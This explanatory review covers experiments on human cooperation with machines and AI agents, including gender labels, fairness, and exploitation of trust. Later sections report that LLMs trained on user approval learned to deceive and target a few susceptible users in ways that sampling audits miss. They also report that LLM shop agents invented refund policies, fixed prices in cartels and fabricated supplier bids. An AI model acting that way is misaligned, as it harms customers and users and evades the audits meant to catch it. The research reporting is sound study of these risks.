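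Honesty about being a machine therefore also leaves people worse off, since participants who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with machines may decide to give up honesty for efficiency. A machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing what it is, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare hiding a machine's identity with orchestra auditions in which a screen hides the player's identity from the jury. They note, however, that the screen makes hiring fairer as well as better, while machines have no claim to fair treatment in this sense, and hiding them may conflict with respect for the people they deal with.

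Some laws already limit designers' choice about whether to disclose that a system is an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A California law forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A designer who has to disclose, or thinks it right to, needs another way to recover the lost cooperation.

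### Letting people know who benefits

Participants in that experiment were told whether their partner was a bot, but not what would happen to the bot's earnings. Of the 160 experiments with machine partners reviewed in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), 132 gave participants no information about the machine's earnings.

They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, about 900 of whom made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two divisions of money, one of which was better for them. In some groups, the other side was a passive recipient. In others, the other side had first left the decision to the participant, which could be kind or unkind depending on the alternative it had given up. The groups also differed in who or what was on the other side and who received its money.

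| Other side | Who receives its money | Less selfish option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 30% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 24% |
| Machine | No information | 14% |
| Machine | The machine | 13% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% |

Telling participants that a person would receive the machine's earnings closed about 60 per cent of the gap between how they treated a person and how they treated a machine whose earnings went unexplained. It also restored reciprocity. Participants gave the machine's payoff more weight after it made a kind move, and the effect was about as strong as with a person. When no person received the earnings, or participants weren't told who did, a kind move made no difference.

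When people aren't told who receives a machine's earnings, they can also believe what suits them. In a study by von Schenk and colleagues, 42 per cent of participants who were told nothing about the earnings said that nobody received the money. Among 150 people who read the same instructions but had no decisions to make, only 18 per cent thought so. A company that doesn't say whom its machine works for may therefore give people an excuse not to return the machine's cooperation.

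Even when the machine played for a person, participants chose the less selfish option 24 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent when they played with a person directly. Distrust cannot explain this gap, because the participant always moved last. The researchers suggest that the machine makes the person behind it seem more distant. A gap also remained in Dvorak and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment and in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' repeated games, where the machine also played for a person. Part of the gap with ChatGPT came from distrust, which a human beneficiary does little to reduce, since someone who expects to be cheated will hold back no matter who gets the money. A human beneficiary makes the machine penalty smaller, but none of these experiments shows that it reliably removes the penalty.

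It is also unclear how far the result extends to businesses. The beneficiaries were another online participant and a programmer, one of the experimenters, who put the money into the research budget. A delivery robot or a sales agent earns money mostly for a company, and people may care less about its shareholders than about someone in their own position.

### Fair agents and generous agents

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that people did not cooperate most with a machine that always cooperated. In their experiment, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before each round, each side sent two messages. The partner was either another student or an agent running on GPT-4, and half of the students knew which. The results below come from that half, with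 144 students in each group, but the main findings were the same in the other half.

The agents differed only in the character their instructions described. The cooperative agent aimed to help its partner and raise their joint result. The selfish agent aimed only to raise its own result. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common one, giving its own slightly more weight. No agent had instructions to cooperate, defect, or keep or break a promise.

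Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with each other. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and less still with selfish ones, by nearly a full standard deviation. With groups of this size, the true difference between fair agents and humans could be anywhere from about a third of a standard deviation against the agents to a tenth in their favour, so students may still cooperate slightly less with fair agents than with each other.

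Constant generosity did worse even though students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. Self-interest does not explain the difference, because defecting paid more against both kinds of agent. The clearest difference was in students' estimates of what other students were doing, which they had a cash incentive to get right. They expected others to cooperate with fair agents, even more than in games between humans. Their estimates for cooperative agents were split, with some expecting others to return the generosity and some expecting them to exploit it.

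This belief was the strongest predictor of whether a student cooperated. The result fits conditional cooperation, since people who do as others do will exploit an agent if they think everyone else does. Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents come closest to how humans behave, because they cooperate but are ready to stop when others don't. An agent that never stops cooperating sets no standard for people to meet. But the students gave their estimates after the last round, so some may have inferred what others did from their own choices.

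The fair agents reached more agreements to cooperate than human pairs did, but occasionally broke them. Human coders who read the agents' reasoning attributed these breaches mainly to an aversion to risk or inequality. Students broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to other students, but less often than promises to the other two kinds of agent.

Wang and colleagues found that human cooperation first rose with the rate at which agents broke promises, then fell steeply and levelled off. Their fitted curve peaks where agents break about 18 per cent of their promises. This does not show that a machine should occasionally break its word, because the curve pools three kinds of agent. Cooperative agents kept their promises, selfish agents often broke them, and fair agents fell in between. Comparing agents that break a few promises with agents that break none therefore largely means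 comparing fair agents with cooperative ones, which also differ in their messages and in how often they cooperate. Wang and colleagues call the relationship correlational. To test whether broken promises raise cooperation, researchers would have to make otherwise identical agents break promises at random.

Even if an agent gained more cooperation by breaking agreements that people kept, doing so would exploit them and would not be justified. An agent could show that its cooperation has limits without lying, by promising less or by saying when it would stop cooperating.

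The students' age and country also limit the result. Karpus and colleagues' trust game had different results in Japan and the United States, so Chinese students may not respond to a generous agent as American or European adults would. Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with three other language models, without human participants, and found that the fair agents again formed agreements and sometimes broke them.

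### Talking with a language model over many rounds

All three kinds of agent in the Chinese experiment could hold a conversation and reach agreements, so fluent talk was not enough to secure cooperation. Talk helped much more in a repeated game. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British university laboratories play seven prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Participants knew whether their partner was GPT-5.2 or another person.

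| Partner | Free-form chat | Participants | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single conversation at the start of each game raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 behaved much the same with and without chat. It cooperated on the first move in roughly nine or more games out of ten, then mostly copied its partner's last move. In the games without chat, the human defected first in 99.6 per cent of the cases where cooperation broke down.

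Those defections lost players points. In a game of average length, five rounds, against a partner that copies the player's last move, someone who always cooperates earns 150 points. Someone who always defects earns 105, with 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one. Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40 per cent of participants without chat followed a strategy of always defecting. These people either hoped to exploit the AI or feared that it would exploit them, and both groups misjudged it. With chat, the estimated share dropped to around 5 per cent or less.

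The likely reason is that people learned from the conversation what to expect. The AI often stated a rule, such as matching whatever its partner did, and then followed it. A machine that can retaliate can also advertise its reliability without inviting exploitation, because knowing its rule reassures distrustful people that cooperating is safe and gives would-be exploiters a reason not to defect.

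Participants also seem to have responded differently to the AI than to people. With a human partner and chat before every round, the most common estimated strategy was to copy the partner's last move (40 per cent), whereas with the AI it was to cooperate unconditionally (also 40 per cent). The second figure is uncertain because, until a defection occurs, participants who would punish one act the same as those who wouldn't. In the two AI groups with chat, fewer than one round in six followed a defection and could help distinguish them.

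Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty once people could talk. Cooperation was 8 points higher with the AI than with a person, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the group with human partners and the group without chat played in Birmingham. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round, but only 40 seconds with a person, to allow for delays in the AI's replies. These differences could plausibly produce a gap of 8 points, but are unlikely to produce one of 35. Because no pairs of people played without chat, the experiment cannot show whether this game would have a machine penalty without it.

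The result agrees with Crandall and colleagues' finding that cooperation in repeated games depended on messages. It adds that messages work when people know their partner is a machine. Both results depend on people meeting the same partner again within the game. A driver who will never see the same car again can learn less from its promises, unless all cars of that make follow the same rule and drivers come to know it.

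### Gender labels

Other designers have tried to make machines seem more human. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of earlier work, human-like faces and emotional expressions have had little effect on cooperation, while female cues such as long hair have sometimes increased it. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri tested gender on its own in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2025). They told 402 people in the United Kingdom that their partners in one-off prisoner's dilemmas were humans or AI bots, and gave each partner one of four gender labels. Participants also predicted what each partner would do.

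| Partner's label | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

The labels affected cooperation far more than whether the partner was human or AI. Across all labels, people cooperated with humans 50.7 per cent of the time and with AI bots 47.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels may have made the bots seem more human. Every bot had a gender label, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

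People cooperated 6.5 points more with a bot labelled female than with one that does not identify with a gender, with a margin of error from about zero to 13. But in 49 per cent of defections against partners labelled female, human or AI, participants had expected the partner to cooperate, so they were trying to exploit it. For partners labelled male the figure was 18 per cent, and most people who defected did so because they expected the partner to defect. Exploitation was most common against bots labelled female. These were also the only bots with which people cooperated significantly less than with humans of the same label, though with four such comparisons one could be significant by chance.

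Labelling a machine as female draws on the expectation that women cooperate, which some people treat as a chance to exploit the machine. Bazazi and colleagues accept that discriminating against a bot may be no great wrong in itself, but they object that it could foster harmful habits and worsen discrimination between people. A company that used the label would gain cooperation from a stereotype while women bore the risk. People also learn nothing true from the label about how the machine will behave or whom it serves, as they could from a rule that the machine keeps or the name of a person who benefits.

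## How a learning system comes to exploit trust and reciprocity

A machine that can win people's cooperation can also learn to give little in return if its training rewards only its own gain and it can predict how people will respond to its moves.

### A trustee trained to earn

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed this with a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person playing the investor received 20 units and chose how many to pass to the trustee, played by a program. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled sum.

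The researchers first recorded 232 people, recruited online, playing with a trustee that repaid at random. (The article calls the investor random, but people filled that role, and Dezfouli and colleagues' online demonstration uses random repayments.) People generally invested more after the trustee returned a larger share.

The researchers used these records to build a learner model, a small neural network that predicts a person's next investment from the game so far. The model stood in for people during training because a program that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people could play.

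The researchers then trained the trustee against the learner model. Its reward in each round was the money it kept: the tripled investment minus the repayment. Its inputs were the investment, the round number and the learner model's internal state, which summarises the history of the game. They tried 18 combinations of training settings, tested each in 15,000 simulated games and kept the best.

Finally, 209 new people played against the trained trustee. The learner model now only tracked each person's moves, without making any choices, so the trustee always had a current forecast of how that person would react.

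The trustee repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75 per cent, which encouraged larger investments later. The trustee earned significantly more than one that repaid at random.

The training included no mention of trust or betrayal, and the payoffs alone explain the pattern. Each extra unit a person invests later brings the trustee up to three units, so returning *r* units can benefit the trustee only if it raises later investments by more than *r*/3 in total. The number of later investments that a repayment can raise falls from nine in the first round to zero in the last.

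### The same program with a different goal

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a trustee to be fair. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' totals. The records, the learner model and the learning method were the same as before.

If the investor sends 10 of the 20 units, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee then returns 10, the investor has 10 + 10 = 20 and the trustee has 30 − 10 = 20. In general, an investor who sends *I* units and gets *r* back ends with 20 − *I* + *r*, and the trustee ends with 3*I* − *r*. They end with equal amounts when *r* = 2*I* − 10.

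| Invested | Trustee receives | Repayment that makes them equal | Each ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The fairness-seeking trustee could not return exactly a third, but it came close with the 155 people who played against it, returning around 30 per cent on average after investments of about 10 units. A gain-seeking trustee in the last round would keep all 30 units and leave the investor with 10.

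When the investment is below 5 units, no repayment can make the players' earnings equal, because the trustee would have to return a negative amount. The fairness-seeking trustee therefore also repaid small early investments generously, until people invested enough for it to even out total earnings. People invested more over the rounds, and the final gap in earnings was smaller than with either the gain-seeking or the random trustee.

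Both programs began by building trust, and an investor who judged them by their early repayments could easily have mistaken one for the other. They differed in what their designers had chosen to reward.

The method also depends on a good model of people, as another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues illustrates. People repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might give a small reward. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could choose when. It assigned one square's rewards when people were likely to choose that square, and the other's when they were unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the favoured square 70 per cent of the time. In simulations, the learner model chose it 76 per cent of the time against this program, but only 58 per cent against a program that had learned to steer a standard learning algorithm instead of people.

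The stakes in the trust game were small. Each unit was worth one cent, so someone who never invested would have earned $2 on top of a fixed 40 cents. People might watch a trustee more closely if it held their savings.

The learner model also had to predict people's reactions to histories that were rare in its training data. If the random trustee chose each of the five repayments equally often, only about 15 of the 232 people would have received 75 per cent or more in each of the first three rounds. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts can be poor when a trained program leads people into situations unlike those in the training data, and they kept the learner model small to limit the problem. Both trustees did slightly worse with real people than in simulation, so the forecasts were imperfect, but they were accurate enough to make exploitation profitable.

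### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The investors could at least protect themselves by investing less once repayments fell. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a form of exploitation in which the victim maximizes their own earnings by cooperating fully.

They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. An extortionate strategy lets player X enforce a fixed ratio, χ, between the two players' gains above mutual defection:

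s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

Here s_X and s_Y are the average payoffs per round over a long game. The equation holds whatever Y does.

X needs to remember only the previous round. Let p₁ be X's probability of cooperating after both players cooperated, p₂ after only X did, p₃ after only Y did, and p₄ after neither did. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these ways. Press and Dyson proved their result with determinants, but a shorter argument also works. X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Since each of X's moves follows from the round before it, the same share must equal p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

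(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

X alone sets the four coefficients. If X makes each one proportional to (X's payoff − P) − χ(Y's payoff − P) for that outcome, the left side becomes a multiple of (s_X − P) − χ(s_Y − P). Since the left side is zero, s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P), which is the extortion equation.

For a ratio of 3, the table shows the coefficients and the result of dividing them by 26. Any divisor of 13 or more gives valid probabilities.

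| Previous round | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only X cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0% |

If Y cooperates in every round, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. X then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points and Y averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1. If Y always defects, both end up with 1 point per round, so Y does worse by resisting. But Y would earn 3 points per round if both always cooperated.

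The ratio χ cannot usefully grow without limit, because as it rises, the most Y can earn falls towards 1 point and Y has less reason to cooperate. At χ = 1 the strategy is fair, and one version is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

This kind of extortion does not require predicting what the victim will do. Press and Dyson simulated players who kept changing their behaviour to raise their own score. Against a fixed strategy with a ratio of 5, all of them ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 points per round, while the extortioner earned 3.94. A player who realises that the extortioner might change strategy can refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms. Refusing can work against a machine that learns from it, but not against one with a fixed policy, unless enough refusals lead the owner to replace it.

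Press and Dyson's result shows that one-sided strategies of this kind exist for a reward-seeking learner to find. But they found the strategies by algebra, so whether a system would discover them in training remains open.

But extortioners do badly against each other. Because they never cooperate after mutual defection, two of them end up defecting for good and earn 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) adds that any advantage extortioners gained by recognising each other would not last, since their opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition. A company would therefore lose by making its agents extortionate if they mostly deal with copies of themselves, a problem that agents dealing only with people don't face.

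### People refuse, at a cost

The theory predicts that people who want to earn as much as possible will give in to extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 biology students in Germany, who each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The instructions did not specify whether the opponent was a person or a program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, or 10 cents per point in Press and Dyson's game.

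Thirty students faced an extortionate program, with a ratio of 3 or 1.5. The other thirty faced a generous program, which also rewarded cooperation but never earned more than its partner in the long run. Against either program, a student would earn the most by cooperating in every round.

| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation, all rounds | 34% | 68% |
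| First ten rounds | 30% | 53% |
| Last ten rounds | 40% | 76% |
| Program's earnings per round, strong version | 19.2 cents | 23.7 cents |
| Program's earnings per round, mild version | 20.8 cents | 23.5 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as was mathematically guaranteed, but less than the generous programs did. The stronger extortionate program would have earned about 37 cents per round with a fully cooperative partner. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with only one in thirty of those playing generous programs.

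Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. Against the stronger extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. A student who refused for the whole game would have earned €6, compared with about €11.50 for cooperating fully. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

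Some of the students may not have meant to punish anyone. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected, as conditional cooperators do. Someone who copied the stronger extortioner's last move would end up in permanent mutual defection, because that program never cooperates after both sides have defected. The generous programs sometimes do, so a player who copies them loses less. Whether or not the students meant it as punishment, their reciprocity protected them from the worst of the extortion, even when they had not worked out what the program was doing.

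### When extortion pays

That protection failed when people knew they were playing a computer and had many rounds to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play against either the stronger extortionate program or the stronger generous one. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether the students knew their opponent was a computer.

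When students didn't know, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one in both the 60-round and the 500-round games. When they did know, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated with the extortionate program 56 per cent of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent in the last 100. Half of the extortionate programs earned more than the 3 points per round that steady mutual cooperation yields.

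The enforced ratio implies that students facing the extortionate program earned about 1.65 points per round, compared with about 2.75 with the generous program. Making the program extortionate therefore raised its own earnings by 0.7 points per round and lowered the student's by 1.1.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine than from a person. If so, the indifference that lets people exploit a cooperative machine also makes them less likely to resist a greedy one. Telling people they are dealing with a machine may therefore make extortion more profitable.

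Experiments between people show that incentives matter too. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other but succeed only when extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. Otherwise, their attempts made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), the player who finished ahead received a bonus. Extortioners then held out against their partners' refusals, and the partners gave in. Rewarding a negotiating agent for doing better than the other side, instead of for the value of its deals, creates a similar incentive.

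A service that people use every day and know is automated is more like the long games in which people knew they were playing a computer than like the German experiment. But the students could not switch to another partner. Customers who can leave for a fairer competitor can deprive the extortioner of everything it would have gained from them, and may lose nothing themselves.

### Learning from users' approval

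In these games the program gained money. A chat assistant can instead learn from its users' approval, such as a thumbs-up on an answer. Users who give honest feedback help improve the system, but a system trained to maximise approval can exploit them by telling them what they want to hear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

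Tests can miss the manipulation because so few users are susceptible to it. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and an inspector reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them. A model that treats everyone else well would then pass. An average satisfaction score would not reveal the problem either, since the manipulated users are satisfied.

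Williams and colleagues also tried further safety training and used another language model to filter bad examples out of the training data. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often real assistants manipulate users.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Unlike in the simulations, the users were real people, and their feedback probably helped cause the fault. The fault was also cruder than the one in the simulations, because the flattery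 was widespread enough for users to notice within days, whereas targeting a few susceptible people would have been harder to see.

### Shops told to maximise profit

Agents built on language models can also exploit customers when their goal comes from their instructions rather than from further training. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied this with Andon Labs, which had helped Anthropic set up its office shop. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, they had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each run a vending-machine business for a year in simulation. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and sodas, and had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and handle complaints. Its instructions were to maximise profit, and they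 neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

A shop handling a refund request is like the second mover in a trust game. The customer has already trusted it with their money, and the shop gains at their expense if it keeps the payment for a faulty product. Agents denied refunds by calling defects normal variation and invented company policies that ruled out returns. When four agents shared a market and could email each other, some fixed prices. Three of them formed a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one found another undercutting the agreed prices.

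The simulation also charged agents $2 per day and a fee for the text they processed, so considering a complaint cost money. In their reasoning logs, the agents went from weighing each refund request carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. An agent can thus come to ignore complaints just to save effort, which harms customers as much as a plan to cheat them would.

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the agents' misconduct was deliberate, since they did it to raise profits. The logs support him where an agent stated this reason. The law often depends on intent, so it may matter whether an agent reasoned about a refund or never looked at the request. Soltes also notes that responsibility is hard to assign among the company that deployed the agent, the firm that built the model and the manager who chose to use it.

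The study, a working paper under peer review, used simulated customers who could not complain to a consumer agency, sue or post a warning. The simulated profit therefore overstates what a real shop would earn by cheating, at least if it depends on its reputation. The result contrasts with Anthropic's office shop in 2025, where an earlier model gave discounts to staff who asked. The model, the customers and the instructions all differed, so it is unclear which of these made one model overgenerous and the other stingy.

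Conduct has not steadily improved in newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels in the company's shop simulation, but less often than earlier models, and that it was better aligned overall but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier misconduct. Claude Opus 5 then set a record in the simulation while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

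A comparison of three models cannot establish that misconduct caused the higher earnings, since the models differ in many other ways. But a company choosing among them on simulated profit alone would have picked the one that ignored its customers' complaints. Buyers' choices can therefore favor misconduct, as rewarding gain does in training, even if every developer tries to prevent it.

### Auditing for covert steering

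The gain-seeking trustee never broke the rules, and an honest player might have made any one of its repayments. An inspector would have to look for the exploitation in the pattern of repayments over time.

*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes looking for exploitation in the behaviour of the people a system may be steering. The audit fits a neural network with only four internal units to the record of one person's choices and rewards. It then calculates the network's fixed points, which are the states it would settle into if the same choice and outcome kept recurring. For example, it estimates how strongly a person would lean towards an option after choosing it repeatedly without reward. If the estimate is far outside the range for people whom nobody is steering, the audit flags the record.

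They tried this on two kinds of task that Dezfouli and colleagues had also used. In one, people choose between two options with hidden rewards. In the other, they press a key when they see a common signal and hold back when they see a rare one, and the steering program times the rare signals to cause mistakes. In the choice task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 when a program controlled the rewards. If these values are read as log-odds, the chance of choosing the option rose from 44 to 75 per cent. People kept favouring an option after it stopped being rewarded, an effect a program can produce by rewarding the option heavily at first and only occasionally afterwards.

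People's behaviour before the steering also predicted how susceptible they would be to it, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36 per cent resisted, and these people had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. A platform could use such a forecast to protect the most susceptible people or to target them.

George and colleagues describe the audit as ready for deployment, but their evidence comes from two laboratory tasks in which people have no partner, so neither involves trust, repayment or a promise. In the trust game, a sign of exploitation would be that people keep investing after repayments have fallen, and a method that works on button presses may or may not detect this. The audit also needs records of how people behave when nobody is steering them. Dezfouli and colleagues had such records from their random trustee, but a commercial platform that has always adjusted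 its rewards to hold users' attention may have none.

Even a reliable audit of this kind would detect influence, which is not always exploitation. The fairness-seeking trustee also changed how people behaved, but it left them with a more equal share of the money. To tell the two trustees apart, an auditor would need to see what each side earned over the whole game, and especially what the program returned once it had nothing more to gain from being trusted.

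## Requests for help and appeals to sympathy

A machine that cannot do a task can ask a person to do it. If the request is truthful, the person knows what is being asked and can refuse, unlike the investors whom a trained program steered through ten rounds of a trust game. But requests can also be false, too frequent or hard to refuse.

### Robots that ask

CoBot-2, a wheeled robot from Carnegie Mellon University, ran errands in an office building. It could find its own way, but it had no arms, so it could not pick up a parcel or press a lift button. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how it asked for help instead. People who had booked an errand on its website loaded and unloaded it. At the lift, it asked whoever was there to press the button, say which lift was coming and hold the door.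 These people were taking the lift anyway, so helping took little extra effort.

Over two weeks the robot completed 140 errands in 9 hours and 13 minutes. It waited 62 minutes for help with the lift, an average of just under a minute for each of the 66 errands that crossed floors, and 78 minutes for the people who had booked it. These two waits took up about a quarter of the total time. It spent another 36 minutes waiting for someone to move out of its way. Veloso and colleagues suggest that people help so that the robot will be available to serve them in turn, which may be true of some, though people who had never booked it also helped.

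When nobody is at the lift, the robot can wait or fetch someone from an office. Waiting bothers nobody but may take a long time, while fetching is quicker but interrupts someone's work. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, had the robot calculate an expected cost for each office. If every willing helper is also able to help, their formula simplifies to

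cost = T + α[A + w(B + hU)] + (1 − αw)R

T is the penalty for the robot's trip to the office, α is the probability that someone is in, and A is the penalty for interrupting them. They agree to help with probability w, which depends on how busy they are and how recently and how often the robot has asked them before. B is the penalty for walking to the lift. U is the annoyance of finding someone else already there who could have helped, which happens with probability h. R is a fixed penalty for having to try elsewhere.

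Suppose two people are in their offices, with A = 1, U = 2, h = 0.2 and R = 10. The nearer person (T = B = 1) helped yesterday and has a 40 per cent chance of agreeing. The other is twice as far away but has an 80 per cent chance. Asking the nearer person has a cost of 8.6 and asking the farther one 6.9, so the robot asks the farther one. The helper bears A, B and U, and the robot adds them to its own costs when it decides whom to ask.

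Rosenthal and Veloso based the formula on a survey of 50 people. Of the respondents, 69 per cent said they would help again within eight hours if nobody else had been at the lift, but only 47 per cent said so if they had walked there and found someone who could have helped instead.

The robot always waits at the lift for help first. If nobody comes in the time it would take to fetch someone, it goes to fetch someone. This rule comes from a puzzle about a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last, and who should rent skis until the rent adds up to the price of a pair, then buy. With this rule, the robot never needs more than about twice the time that fetching someone at once would have taken. In simulations, it found help faster than by waiting at the lift indefinitely. Compared with always fetching someone, the rule halved the number of offices the robot visited on a floor where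 people used the lift every 5 minutes, and cut it by a fifth where they used it every 10 minutes.

In the real building, help at first came after a minute on average, much faster than those intervals suggested. Rosenthal and Veloso explain that people often followed the robot around out of curiosity. By the time they tested the new rule, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before it went to look for someone. A designer who measures people's helpfulness only in the weeks after a launch will probably overestimate it.

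### A test for a fair request

To tell a fair request from exploitation, it helps to ask whether the need is real, whether the asker is honest about what it is and whom it works for, whether the request is easy to refuse, and who benefits.

An asker who lies about their need or identity gets help that people might not have given if they had known the truth. If refusing would have bad consequences for someone, they may help only to avoid them. Who benefits does not by itself determine whether a request is exploitative, because people are free to give their time to anyone, including a profitable company. Who benefits matters most when the request has another fault. An asker that lies, takes the whole benefit and gives nothing back is exploiting the person who helps.

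CoBot passes easily because it has no arms, is plainly a robot, and runs errands for people in the same building, and because anyone can take the lift without it. Its weakest point is visiting someone's office, since the person can refuse only after being interrupted. The formula limits such visits by counting the interruption against them.

### Unpaid help for delivery robots

Delivery robots on public pavements also need help, but mostly from people who are not using them. *With a Little Help of Humans*, by Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), documents people who voluntarily helped commercial robots stuck in snow. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) cites field observations of robots that needed someone to press the button at a traffic light or help them past an obstacle. According to *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), observers in a US city saw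 people help some stuck robots and ignore others.

Police officers in Tallinn stopped traffic for a delivery robot that had just freed itself from the snow. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* quotes the department's Facebook post, in which the police wrote that the robot had been looking around "with a sad face" because no car would stop, and urged people to be humane towards robots. It was the officers who described the robot as sad, so a machine can benefit from sympathy even if its designers never tried to arouse any.

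The objection is that such help is unpaid work for a company. Dobrosovestnova and Reinboth (2023), in *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care*, ask whether it counts as invisible labour, but also describe it as a form of care that companies take advantage of and researchers rarely appreciate. *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025), a study of Starship's delivery robots in Tallinn, adds that people may see the help as an unnecessary dependency. It also reports that the robots gave local people a sense of pride.

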